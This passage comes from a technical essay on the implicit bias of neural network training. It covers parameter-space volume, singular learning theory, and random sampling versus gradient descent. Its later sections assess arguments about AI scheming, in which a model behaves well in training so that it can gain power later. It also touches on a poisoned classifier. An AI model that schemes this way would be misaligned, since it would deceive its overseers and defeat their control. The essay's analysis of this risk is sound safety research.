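Mingard and colleagues call the remaining differences second-order effects, but these can matter in practice. With Adam and the classification loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered the error to 2.14%.

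Random labels caused a much larger discrepancy. When 20% of the training labels were random, the test error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. Mingard and colleagues suggest that differences in volume are smaller on such data, so other influences on training have more effect. If so, volume is a much better guide to what SGD finds on clean, easy data than on noisy data. The Gaussian process only approximates random draws from a finite network. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) samples finite networks more directly and reports that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows.

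### The volume around one trained network

Counting how often random draws produce the same function is impossible for a language model, because no two draws would ever match. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the probability that random initialization lands in a region around one set of trained weights. This probability is called the local volume. A setting of the weights belongs to the region if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network stays below a limit, usually 0.01, at every point on the straight line from the trained weights to that setting. The divergence compares the networks' output probabilities and does not require correct labels.

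To estimate the volume, the method picks random directions and searches along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. In n dimensions, ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, and the method adjusts this for the initialization distribution. When n is large, a few directions with very large r dominate the average, and a random sample almost never contains one.

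For example, suppose the region is a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10. A random direction reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.41, but a ball with the same volume has radius 3.16. A typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about (3.16/1.41)¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁵⁰. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵏ is at most 10⁻ᵏ, so the estimate is a reliable lower bound, and a method that gives a larger one is more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose raised their estimates by using Adam's record of squared gradients to sample flatter directions more often, but they do not know how far the estimates still are from the true volume.

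For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a local volume of about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That is about 12 decimal digits per weight, more than the seven or so that a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. The excess could come partly from underestimating the volume and partly from trained weights that lie far out in the tails of the initialization distribution, where even a wide region has little probability.

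They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. One had an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fitted its ordinary training data but generalized worse. It ended with a smaller local volume than the other network, even when they measured the divergence only on ordinary training images, where the two behaved alike. Its volume was the larger one for much of training, but fell below the other's after about 30,000 steps, around when the poisoned network began to overfit.

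This fits the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize because good solutions fill most of the volume among those that fit. But the poisoned network had to learn wrong answers in addition to the task, so a smaller volume is unsurprising. The comparison also rests on two lower bounds with unknown gaps. And volume is only one of two factors that determine where training ends. For two regions A and B with low training loss, Scherlis and Belrose write

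P(training ends in A)/P(training ends in B) = (volume of A/volume of B) × (density in A/density in B),

where the density is the factor by which training makes a weight setting more likely than it was at initialization, averaged over the region. A version of the hypothesis they find plausible says that the first ratio matters more than the second. The poisoning experiment estimates only the first.

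They also argue that natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much the function changes, should generalize badly. Ordinary gradient descent moves through parameter space, where simple functions take up more room. They argue that natural gradient descent loses this advantage because it undoes the distortion between parameter space and function space. They suggest that Adam does the same to a lesser extent, which would explain why it often generalizes worse than SGD. They don't test natural gradient descent experimentally, and the argument seems incomplete, because training would still start from random weights, which usually give a simple function in a ReLU network. Adam also can't undo much of the distortion if, as Mingard and colleagues found in their 2020 comparison, it too roughly follows the Bayesian probabilities.

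### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, describes how the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks as the loss tolerance c decreases. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c goes to zero, V(c) shrinks roughly like c^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

If the loss is u² + v², the region where the loss is at most c is a disc of area πc, so λ = 1. For the two-weight neuron with loss ½(vw − 6)², the minima form a curve and the region is a strip around it whose width is proportional to √c, so λ = 1/2. Dividing c by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's area by only 10. With N weights, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upward in every direction, and less if some directions are flat.

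In Bayesian inference with n examples, the posterior is mostly concentrated on weights whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. These weights fill a volume of order n^(−λ), so of two equally good minima, the one with smaller λ becomes more probable relative to the other as n grows. If its λ is smaller by 1, ten times as many examples multiply its relative probability by ten.

The coefficient λ describes how fast a region's volume shrinks as the tolerance is tightened, while local volume is the region's size at one chosen tolerance, so a region can shrink slowly and still be small. Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume in Pythia shrank about as fast as it would in a bowl that curves in all N directions, for which λ is N/2. Other researchers' estimates of λ are well below that. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using the divergence instead of the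 loss, or from the Gaussian distribution, which limits how much a flat direction can contribute.

### Volume depends on how we draw the weights

The volume of a low-loss region can be infinite, so we have to choose a probability distribution over the weights. This choice can change which function is more probable. In the three-weight model, if each weight is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the probability of the identity function rises from 12.5% to 73%.

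Changing coordinates has the same effect. If we replace the product w₁w₂w₃ with a single binary weight, the model computes the same two functions, but now each has probability 1/2. For continuous weights, Teney and colleagues compare the choice of parameters to the choice between Cartesian and polar coordinates in a plane. A uniform draw from a disc lands within half the radius of the centre 25% of the time, but drawing the radius and the angle uniformly raises this to 50%. With a suitable change of coordinates, we could turn almost any smooth distribution over the weights into any other. Dinh and colleagues raised the same objection to flatness. The local learning coefficient avoids it, because a smooth change of coordinates multiplies small volumes near a minimum by a roughly constant factor and leaves the exponent unchanged. For the same reason, the coefficient does not measure how large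 the volume is.

The bound on P(f) applies only to distributions that have a short description, which restricts the choice somewhat. A distribution concentrated around the weights of a poisoned network would make that network's function highly probable, but describing the distribution would require listing the weights. In the Boolean ReLU experiment, the choice among simple distributions made little difference. This is partly because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number cannot change the sign of its output. In tanh networks, the scale of the weights matters a great deal, as the comparison of σ = 1 with σ = 8 showed.

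The initialization distribution is a natural choice because training starts there, but another distribution may better describe where training ends. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of trained weights was about a tenth of the value they had assumed in their error bounds. When they used the measured variance instead, the bounds rose above 50%, worse than guessing. In their Boolean experiments, the optimizer also matched the Gaussian process much less closely when they assumed a standard deviation of 1 for the weights instead of 10.

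## Would random sampling generalize as well as gradient descent?

If most of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data generalizes well, a network found without an optimizer should generalize too. The most direct test is guess and check, which draws random weights until a draw fits every training example. The result is a random sample from the initialization distribution, restricted to weights that fit the training data. Because the method uses no gradients, any success on new inputs must come from the architecture, the weight distribution and the data.

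### Two meanings of volume

Researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for two different claims. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko take it to mean that, among weights with zero training error, those with low test error fill a large volume. Scherlis and Belrose's local volume is instead the size of the low-loss region around one trained network.

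Good solutions can occupy more total volume than bad ones without occupying the largest single region. Suppose one region of bad solutions has volume 10, and a thousand separate regions of good solutions have volume 1 each. Guess and check would return a good network 99% of the time even though the largest region is bad, so it tests only the claim about total volume.

Pakman and colleagues doubt that even this claim is a fundamental explanation, because generalization depends on the target function as well as on the architecture and training set. When the target is simple, they attribute the large volume of good solutions to the preference for simple functions. Any result of the test therefore holds only for the task and the way of drawing the weights that were used.

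### Guess and check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several methods that use no gradients, including guess and check. These methods are practical only with few training examples, and in that setting their test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. The researchers concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

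They could not compare the networks by training loss alone, because scaling up the weights of a perfectly fitting ReLU network lowers the logistic loss without changing any predicted label. They therefore divided each network's output by the product of its layers' norms and compared networks with similar losses after this normalization. In these comparisons, guess and check had about the same test error as SGD, and its error fell as the networks became wider.

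Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found problems with both the training and the normalization. They repeated the experiment with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fit those images perfectly. When every weight started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the usual Kaiming initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check barely changed, because rescaling the layers of these networks doesn't change the labels they predict.

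Large starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large outputs. As soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, and training nearly stops while the margin is still small. The original comparison was therefore between random networks and networks that SGD had barely trained after they first fit the training images perfectly.

The normalization was misleading for comparing networks of different widths. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on how steeply the output can change with the input, but this bound can become looser as the layers get wider. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they measured at any training or test image. Among networks with similar losses under this normalization, guess and check got *worse* with width. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs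 no normalization.

By that measure, widening the network improved SGD but barely changed guess and check, apart from a slight improvement for small LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that random weights fit the data also stayed the same. They found this pattern in a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet. Adding depth made guess and check worse, and SGD stagnated or got worse, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

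Another experiment is harder to explain by volume. When SGD started from networks that guess and check had found, which already classified every training image correctly, test accuracy improved in almost every case. The logistic loss was still above zero, so SGD could move from a typical perfect fit to one with higher test accuracy.

These results all come from very small datasets. A random labelling matches 16 binary labels with probability 1 in 65,536 and 32 labels with probability 1 in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 training images for handwritten digits and 24 for CIFAR-10, and they suspect that deeper random networks would do better with more data.

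### Volumes too small to sample

Physicists face a similar problem when they estimate how many states of a material have some rare energy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of their methods, Wang–Landau sampling, to a small classification task. The training set was 40 points on two arms of a spiral, and the networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons. At the same training loss, a typical random network had a test accuracy of 83% to 87%, while networks trained with Adam reached 71% to 78%. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000 narrowed the gap by one to three percentage points.

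In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to larger problems and found similar results. "Entropy" here is the logarithm of the parameter-space volume. On 250 images of handwritten digits, typical random solutions of a 362-parameter network were about 76% accurate, compared with 68% for SGD. Their other tasks used 40 spiral points, 730 house prices and 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Random solutions had a larger advantage in narrow networks, and in one example the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

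These results seem to contradict Peleg and Hein's, but the networks are very small, and Adam and SGD may get stuck more easily in them. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* proposes a similar explanation for networks that generalize only long after fitting their training data. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes trapped in a glassy state. Random sampling can't get stuck this way because it doesn't follow a path through parameter space. If random sampling outperforms an optimizer that works poorly, that is weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis than if it matches one that works well.

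### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the earlier results conflicted because the training sets differed in size. Guess and check had supported the optimizer on small datasets, while volume estimates had supported random sampling on larger ones. To test this, they trained and sampled the same networks on 30, 300 and 600 images. The base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and 75,958 weights, each restricted to −1 or 1.

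Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The researchers want to know which Q has the largest g when A is perfect. Trying all the weight settings is impossible, so Wang–Landau sampling improves an estimate of g during a random walk. It starts with the same estimate for every pair (A, Q) and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and compute the new A and Q.
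2. Accept the change with probability g(current)/g(proposed), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the resulting pair by a factor f, which starts at 2.718, and record a visit there.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, clear the visit counts and replace f with its square root.

The walk ends when f is within about 0.00001 of 1. To see why equal visits give the right answer, suppose a million perfectly fitting networks have 70% test accuracy and ten have 90%. Blind sampling would find the larger group 100,000 times as often. If the estimates of g have the correct ratio, the walk accepts only one in 100,000 proposed moves from the small group to the large one. This exactly offsets the difference in size, so the walk visits both groups equally often. If the visits are unequal, the estimates are still wrong, and step 3 corrects them by raising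 the estimate wherever the walk spends too much time.

To save time, they ran several walks on overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks between them. They also considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-point band. The longest run still took 645 hours, or about 27 days.

The estimated volume fell so quickly on both sides of its peak that guess and check would almost always return a network with close to the accuracy at which the volume peaks. The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent for the base network on handwritten digits. The last column shows the test error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

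| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The gap shrinks by more than half, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce. But some of the shrinkage is unavoidable, because both accuracies are approaching 100%. On handwritten digits, gradient descent's relative advantage grew with more data. Random sampling went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to making 2.2 times as many. Gradient descent also did better with 300 images than random sampling did with 600. The trend is more convincing on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, because the base network's error ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4 as its gap fell from 27.1 to 9.1 points.

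Even when measured in points, the gap does not always shrink as the number of training images grows. In a deeper network trained on handwritten digits, gradient descent's lead fell to 8.3 points at 300 images and then rose to 12.6 at 600. SGD's lead also rose slightly between 300 and 600 images for three of the six combinations of network and dataset. These increases are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they may be noise, but they make the trend less certain between 300 and 600 images than between 30 and 300.

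Binary weights are another limitation. They can't be zero or very small, so the sampled networks provide little evidence about the effect of the starting scale, which mattered so much in Peleg and Hein's comparison. Gradient descent also can't train binary weights directly, so the optimizer updates real-valued copies of them instead. Even the largest dataset contained only 60 images per class.

Dataset size alone can't explain the conflicting results either. Random sampling generalized better than Adam with 40 spiral points but worse than gradient descent with 600 digit images.

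### How many examples does random sampling need?

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) gives a theoretical answer for targets that a smaller "teacher" network can compute. The number of examples needed to generalize depends on the probability p that a single randomly drawn network computes the target function.

The argument is short. If the labels contain no errors, every draw that computes the target fits the training data, so a random draw fits with probability at least p. As before, a function with an error of at least ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the probability that guess and check returns such a function is therefore at most

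(1 − ε)ⁿ/p.

This is below δ once n reaches (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Random sampling can therefore generalize from a realistic amount of data even when it would take far too long to run. For example, if p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, guess and check could need about 10¹⁰⁰ draws, but about 4,700 examples are enough for it to return a network with less than 5% error, with probability 99%.

The probability p is larger than one might expect because a wide network can contain a narrow one in many ways. Suppose the teacher has width w and the large network has width W and depth D. In each layer, w neurons copy the teacher, and the weights into them from all other neurons are zero. The weights into the remaining neurons can take any values. This fixes about wW of the W² weights in each layer, so with w = 10 and W = 1,000, 99% of the weights are free. If each weight has q possible values, including zero, ln(1/p) is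 roughly wWD·ln q, about a hundredth of its value if every weight had to match.

With continuous weights, the probability of drawing exact copies is zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. It also gives the extra neurons strongly negative biases and very small incoming weights from the copied neurons. The ReLU then keeps the extra neurons at zero, so their outgoing weights can take any value in the allowed range. The resulting error bound is of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms, where d is the teacher's depth. The factor d appears because small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer.

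The proof also allows for wrong labels by adding a component to the teacher that produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled input. The combined network then fits all the labels and is still correct almost everywhere else. With m wrong labels, the error bound becomes of order W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound is at least of the order of that share times W. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is therefore uninformative unless far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

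Both results are upper bounds that increase with the width of the large network. They show that random interpolating networks can generalize, but not how these networks compare with ones trained by gradient descent or why widening a network improves SGD.

The same reasoning suggests why 40 examples might be enough in one experiment and 600 too few in another. Suppose functions with 30% error have a million times as much volume as functions with 5% error. Each training example multiplies this ratio by about 0.7/0.95, because the bad functions are less likely to fit it. After 30 examples, the bad functions that still fit have about 100 times as much volume as the good ones. The volumes are equal after about 45 examples, and after 60 the good functions have about 90 times as much. If the initial ratio were 10⁶⁰, the volumes would not be equal until about 450 examples.

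On this account, the outcome depends on the amount of data relative to the logarithm of the volume ratio. The networks in Zhang's spiral experiment had between 116 and 258 parameters, while the binary networks had at least 75,958, so a much later crossover in the binary networks would not be surprising. This is a conjecture, since the experiments also differed in task, optimizer and kind of weights.

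### When width makes random sampling useless

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that guess and check can fail completely where gradient descent succeeds. They studied the recovery of low-rank matrices from weighted sums of their entries, using the factorizations discussed earlier but allowing an activation function between the factors. They measured test error only on sums whose weights were perpendicular to those of every sum in the training data.

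Their first theorem, on width, assumes an antisymmetric activation (σ(−z) = −σ(z)), such as linear, tanh or sine, and independent, symmetrically distributed weights that shrink with width in the usual way. As the width grows, the probability that guess and check achieves a given test error approaches the probability for a single random draw that ignores the training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k at width k.

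This happens because each entry of the product matrix is a sum over many hidden neurons, so the entries approach Gaussian random variables. The antisymmetric activation averages to zero, which makes the entries uncorrelated and, in the limit, independent. For independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, knowing one weighted sum gives no information about a perpendicular one, just as fitting b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 left the perpendicular component random in the earlier linear example.

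Gradient descent does better because, when it starts from small weights, it tends to find low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues that guarantees a low test error for two-layer linear factorizations of any width, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The theorem requires measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and starting weights whose variance, before the usual scaling, shrinks at least as fast as k^(−13.5), where k is the width. The width theorem keeps that variance fixed. The proven contrast is therefore between gradient descent from extremely small weights and random weights of ordinary size.

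The width theorem also uses a fixed training-loss threshold for guess and check to accept a network, so it doesn't rule out that a stricter threshold at each width would restore generalization. The researchers prove a version without a fixed threshold, but only under much stronger assumptions.

### When depth makes it perfect

Their second theorem reaches the opposite conclusion. For a network of depth D with linear activations and Gaussian weights, guess and check has probability at most of order 1/D of returning a matrix whose test loss exceeds a constant times the training threshold. The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix has rank one and norm one, that the measurements roughly preserve the size of matrices of rank up to two, and that the random weights are rescaled so their product has norm one.

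Multiplying many random matrices makes the product much more sensitive to one direction than to all others. If each layer doubled the ratio between the two largest singular values, ten layers would make it about 1,000. A deep random product is therefore nearly rank-one before any data is used. Because different rank-one matrices give different measurements, a nearly rank-one matrix that fits the measurements must be close to the unknown matrix.

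Depth helps here because it favours rank-one matrices, which the task requires. The theorem doesn't cover higher-rank targets, for which a strong preference for rank one could be a disadvantage.

In experiments with rank-one 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than an untrained random draw, and improved as depth increased up to ten layers. Gradient descent with linear or tanh activations worked well throughout. The patterns for guess and check also held for leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover.

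These effects of width and depth don't hold in every setting. In Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, width barely affected guess and check, and depth made it worse. In the binary networks, extra width usually helped it a little. The width theorem is also consistent with the low error that Mingard and colleagues estimated, using a Gaussian process, for infinitely wide random networks on handwritten digits. A new digit resembles some of the training digits, so a random ReLU network's output on the new digit is correlated with its outputs on those training digits, and the training labels carry information about the new label. In the matrix problem, the test measurements are perpendicular to the training measurements, which removes that correlation.

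### How much does the optimizer contribute?

Peleg and Hein's experiment on the digits 0 and 7 gives the clearest comparison, because the architecture and data stay the same. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Restricting random networks to those that fit 16 images raises it to 82.8%, so architecture and data together account for a large improvement without any optimizer. SGD adds less than one percentage point when it starts from large weights and more than 13 when it starts from the usual ones. SGD's contribution therefore depends on the starting weights, even for one network and one training set.

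More data generally narrows the accuracy gap between random sampling and gradient descent, and with enough data random sampling can become more accurate. In Mingard and colleagues' comparison on 10,000 digit images, the Gaussian process was slightly more accurate than SGD on clean labels and much more accurate than trained networks on noisy labels. An optimizer's bias therefore doesn't always improve accuracy over sampling by volume. But that comparison used infinitely wide networks, and direct sampling of finite networks has used much smaller datasets.

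Random sampling and gradient descent can also reach the same test accuracy with different kinds of solutions. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two small transformers that added numbers modulo 67, one found by Wang–Landau sampling and the other trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Both had 100% test accuracy and the same weight norm. The researchers then trained each network to memorize 500 random examples while continuing to train it on the original data. Afterwards, the sampled network still solved about 95% of the original test problems, and the AdamW network about 75%.

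The weights already differed before this extra training. The matrix that produces the attention queries had an effective rank of 96.8 in the sampled network and 2.2 in the AdamW network. The comparison shows that test accuracy on the original task may not reflect differences in the weights that affect what the network computes after further training. It doesn't establish that larger volume makes networks more robust, because it used only one initial network of each kind, and both had a weight norm chosen from a range known to favour generalization.

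## Can counting solutions predict what goals a trained AI will have?

Two networks can agree on every training and test example and still behave differently on other inputs. AI safety researchers worry about one such case, called scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses a narrower definition, in which the AI does this to gain power for itself or other AIs. He put the chance that training produces a schemer at about 25%, assuming ordinary training methods, long and varied tasks, and an AI somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently and understands its training process.

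One argument for this worry counts the goals that would lead to scheming. Whether the argument works depends on what we count.

### The counting argument

Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which it tries to maximize reward. The AI can do well because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins, or because it wants the reward itself. These are fairly specific goals. A schemer, which does well in training in order to gain power later, could want almost anything, such as to maximize the number of paperclips, staples or happy people over all time. Any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now, provided that doing well in training helps it gain power. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that do well. According to the counting argument, this means training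 will probably produce a schemer unless something else prevents it.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has doubts about it, because it treats training as a uniform draw from all the models that do well. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still usually eat it. Training may likewise favour one class of models. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million steps.

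Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. An AI could become a schemer in many ways and still do well in training, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids all of them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. In this version, the number of goals makes scheming plausible but doesn't determine its probability. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

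### The overfitting objection

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning implies that neural networks always overfit. They gave the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that fits those 992 can give any of 19,999 answers to each remaining problem. Only about one in 10^(185 million) of these functions gets more than half of the remaining problems right, yet trained networks do generalize on this task. Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly, as the poisoned image classifier showed.

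Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. These probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. In the earlier model with three binary weights, the identity function has probability 1/2 if we count functions and 1/8 if we count weight settings. They reject the hazy version for the same reason, since "ways to become a schemer" is an even less well-defined set to count. Without the principle, they see little reason to expect scheming and put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

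The objection refutes the strict argument, but it gives weaker support for such a low probability. We know that networks generalize because we can test them on new examples from the same source as the training data. A schemer would pass that test too, because it behaves differently only when it sees an opportunity to gain power. The evidence against overfitting therefore doesn't distinguish schemers from other AIs that generalize well. It shows that bad solutions can be numerous without being likely.

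Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but replied that it did not survey the main arguments for scheming. His report also considers the path training takes. An AI might acquire a long-term goal before it understands its training, then begin to scheme once it does. Or training might replace an imperfect goal with the nearest one that earns full reward, which could be a scheming goal if such goals are common. But he adds that earlier training has already shaped the AI's goal through reward, so a non-scheming goal that earns full reward may be close by.

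The idea of a "nearest" solution is hard to apply to a trained AI's goals. The implicit bias of gradient descent is toward the nearest interpolating solution in a linear model but generally not in a diagonal network, and nobody knows how to measure the distance between goals.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had earlier presented a version of the counting argument, agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but replied that his argument was about parametrizations, the different ways of implementing a function.

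He used the example of fitting points that lie on a line. Many programs memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, but many others compute the line. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. If computing the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can take any values, which gives 2⁹⁰⁰ programs. If memorizing the points takes 600 bits, only 400 are left, and these must also specify any arbitrary behaviour elsewhere. So 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many programs compute the line as memorize the points. The same effect favours networks that contain a smaller "teacher" network, because the teacher leaves most of the large network's weights free.

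This version of the count correctly predicts generalization. But Hubinger also said that we don't understand the parameter space of real networks well enough to run such an argument on it. A critic added that Hubinger had spoken in an earlier talk of "essentially only one" model of a certain aligned kind. The critic said this makes no sense in parameter space, where rescaling alone gives every ReLU network infinitely many equivalent settings. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation and that he usually reasons with simplified priors, such as a prior over circuits.

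Both sides therefore reject a uniform distribution over functions. The critics also accept the initialization distribution as a measure on parameter space. They don't call using it a counting argument, because the distribution is known and they don't need a principle of indifference. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can say how much of that space schemers occupy.

Accurately measuring the volume of each region of parameter space would not be enough to predict a trained AI's goals, because where training ends also depends on how strongly it favours each region. In the tests of random sampling, the strength of this bias varied with the starting weights and the amount of data. Nobody has measured either quantity for scheming.

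### What counts as a goal?

Belrose and Pope also dispute that goals are the right things to count. They contrast goal realism with goal reductionism. Under goal realism, a goal is a distinct cause of behaviour, perhaps stored in a "goal slot" that the rest of the network uses for planning. Replacing paperclips with staples in the slot would leave the planning machinery unchanged, so counting the possible contents makes some sense. Under goal reductionism, a goal is a compact description of a pattern of behaviour. "Wanting staples" then refers to a set of functions, and its probability depends on the volume of weight space that computes them and on what training does. Splitting the set into a thousand more specific goals would increase the count without changing the set's total probability.

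They favour the second view, partly because networks trained as a whole usually outperform ones built from separate modules. They also argue that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. Suppose a hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, with more plans to choose from, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than clever schemes for preventing lawsuits.

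Other researchers replied that a goal can be the best description of a system even if the system has no slot that stores one. A table of every move that a chess program makes would be enormous, while the short description "it tries to win" predicts much the same moves. People don't obviously have goal slots either, and some of them scheme. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an AI's goals are messy, and thinks this makes scheming somewhat less likely, because training would have to redirect a tangle of habits towards long-term power, which seems harder than editing one stored goal.

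The function a network computes is enough to predict its behaviour while its weights are fixed, since a difference in goals that never affects an output has no practical effect. But if training continues, two weight settings that compute the same function can compute different ones after one more gradient step. Internal structure can therefore affect which goals an AI acquires later, even when it doesn't affect current behaviour.

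### Is a scheming goal simpler?

A related argument is that schemers can have simpler goals. A non-schemer's goal has to match what training rewards, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. If training tends to find simple solutions, it should tend to produce schemers.

Random ReLU networks tend to compute functions with compressible outputs, but this result ranks functions, not goals, and nobody has made a comparable measurement for goals such as "be honest" and "maximize paperclips".

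The goal is also only part of what a network has to implement. Carlsmith points out that a capable AI needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward whether or not it schemes. A schemer can therefore be simpler only in the machinery that selects one of these concepts as its goal. It also has to work out that good behaviour now serves its goal later, and watch for chances to act. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that scheming requires unnecessary reasoning, which gives an advantage to AIs that aim more directly at reward or something close to it.

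The result depends heavily on how much the extra machinery shrinks each schemer's share of parameter space, which is unknown. Suppose scheming goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, as in Carlsmith's example. If each schemer's share is 2¹²⁰ times smaller than a non-schemer's, schemers together have about a millionth of the volume of non-schemers. If it is only 2⁸⁰ times smaller, they have about a million times as much. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth just from knowing that networks are biased toward simplicity.

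### Simple solutions that fit worse

The arguments so far compare AIs that do equally well in training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use singular learning theory to show that a simple but wrong solution can win even if it fits the data slightly *worse* than the intended one. In Bayesian inference with n examples, the log-probability of the region around a minimum is approximately

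−(nL + λ log n)

plus a constant that is the same for all regions. Here L is the average loss at the minimum and λ is its local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by ΔL and its coefficient is lower by Δλ. Ignoring smaller terms, it is more probable as long as

n/log n < Δλ/ΔL.

For example, if ΔL is 0.001 and Δλ is 10, the simple solution is more probable up to about 117,000 examples. At 10,000 examples it is more than 10³⁵ times as probable as the intended solution, and at 200,000 the intended solution is nearly 10³⁴ times as probable as the simple one. Training data can therefore specify the right behaviour perfectly and still lead to the wrong one if there are too few examples.

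This argument avoids the main weakness of counting goals, because researchers can estimate both the loss and λ for a trained network. But the formula applies equally well if the intended solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect shortcuts to be simpler because human values involve many rules, exceptions and subtle distinctions. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. A shortcut also need not involve scheming.

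They also acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that Bayesian inference favours, but they cite an experiment on small transformers as evidence that the theory is still a useful guide. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ and a lower loss. The simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized the training data. This result supports the predicted order of learning, but it gives no reason to think that simplicity favours bad behaviour.

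### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning?

Most of the evidence on implicit bias comes from supervised learning, where the dataset is fixed. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn high reward. The model's own outputs determine what it learns from next. The theorems about minimum norms and maximum margins don't apply directly, because there is no fixed set of labels to interpolate.

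Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how a trait can spread even though the reward ignores it. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait changes by

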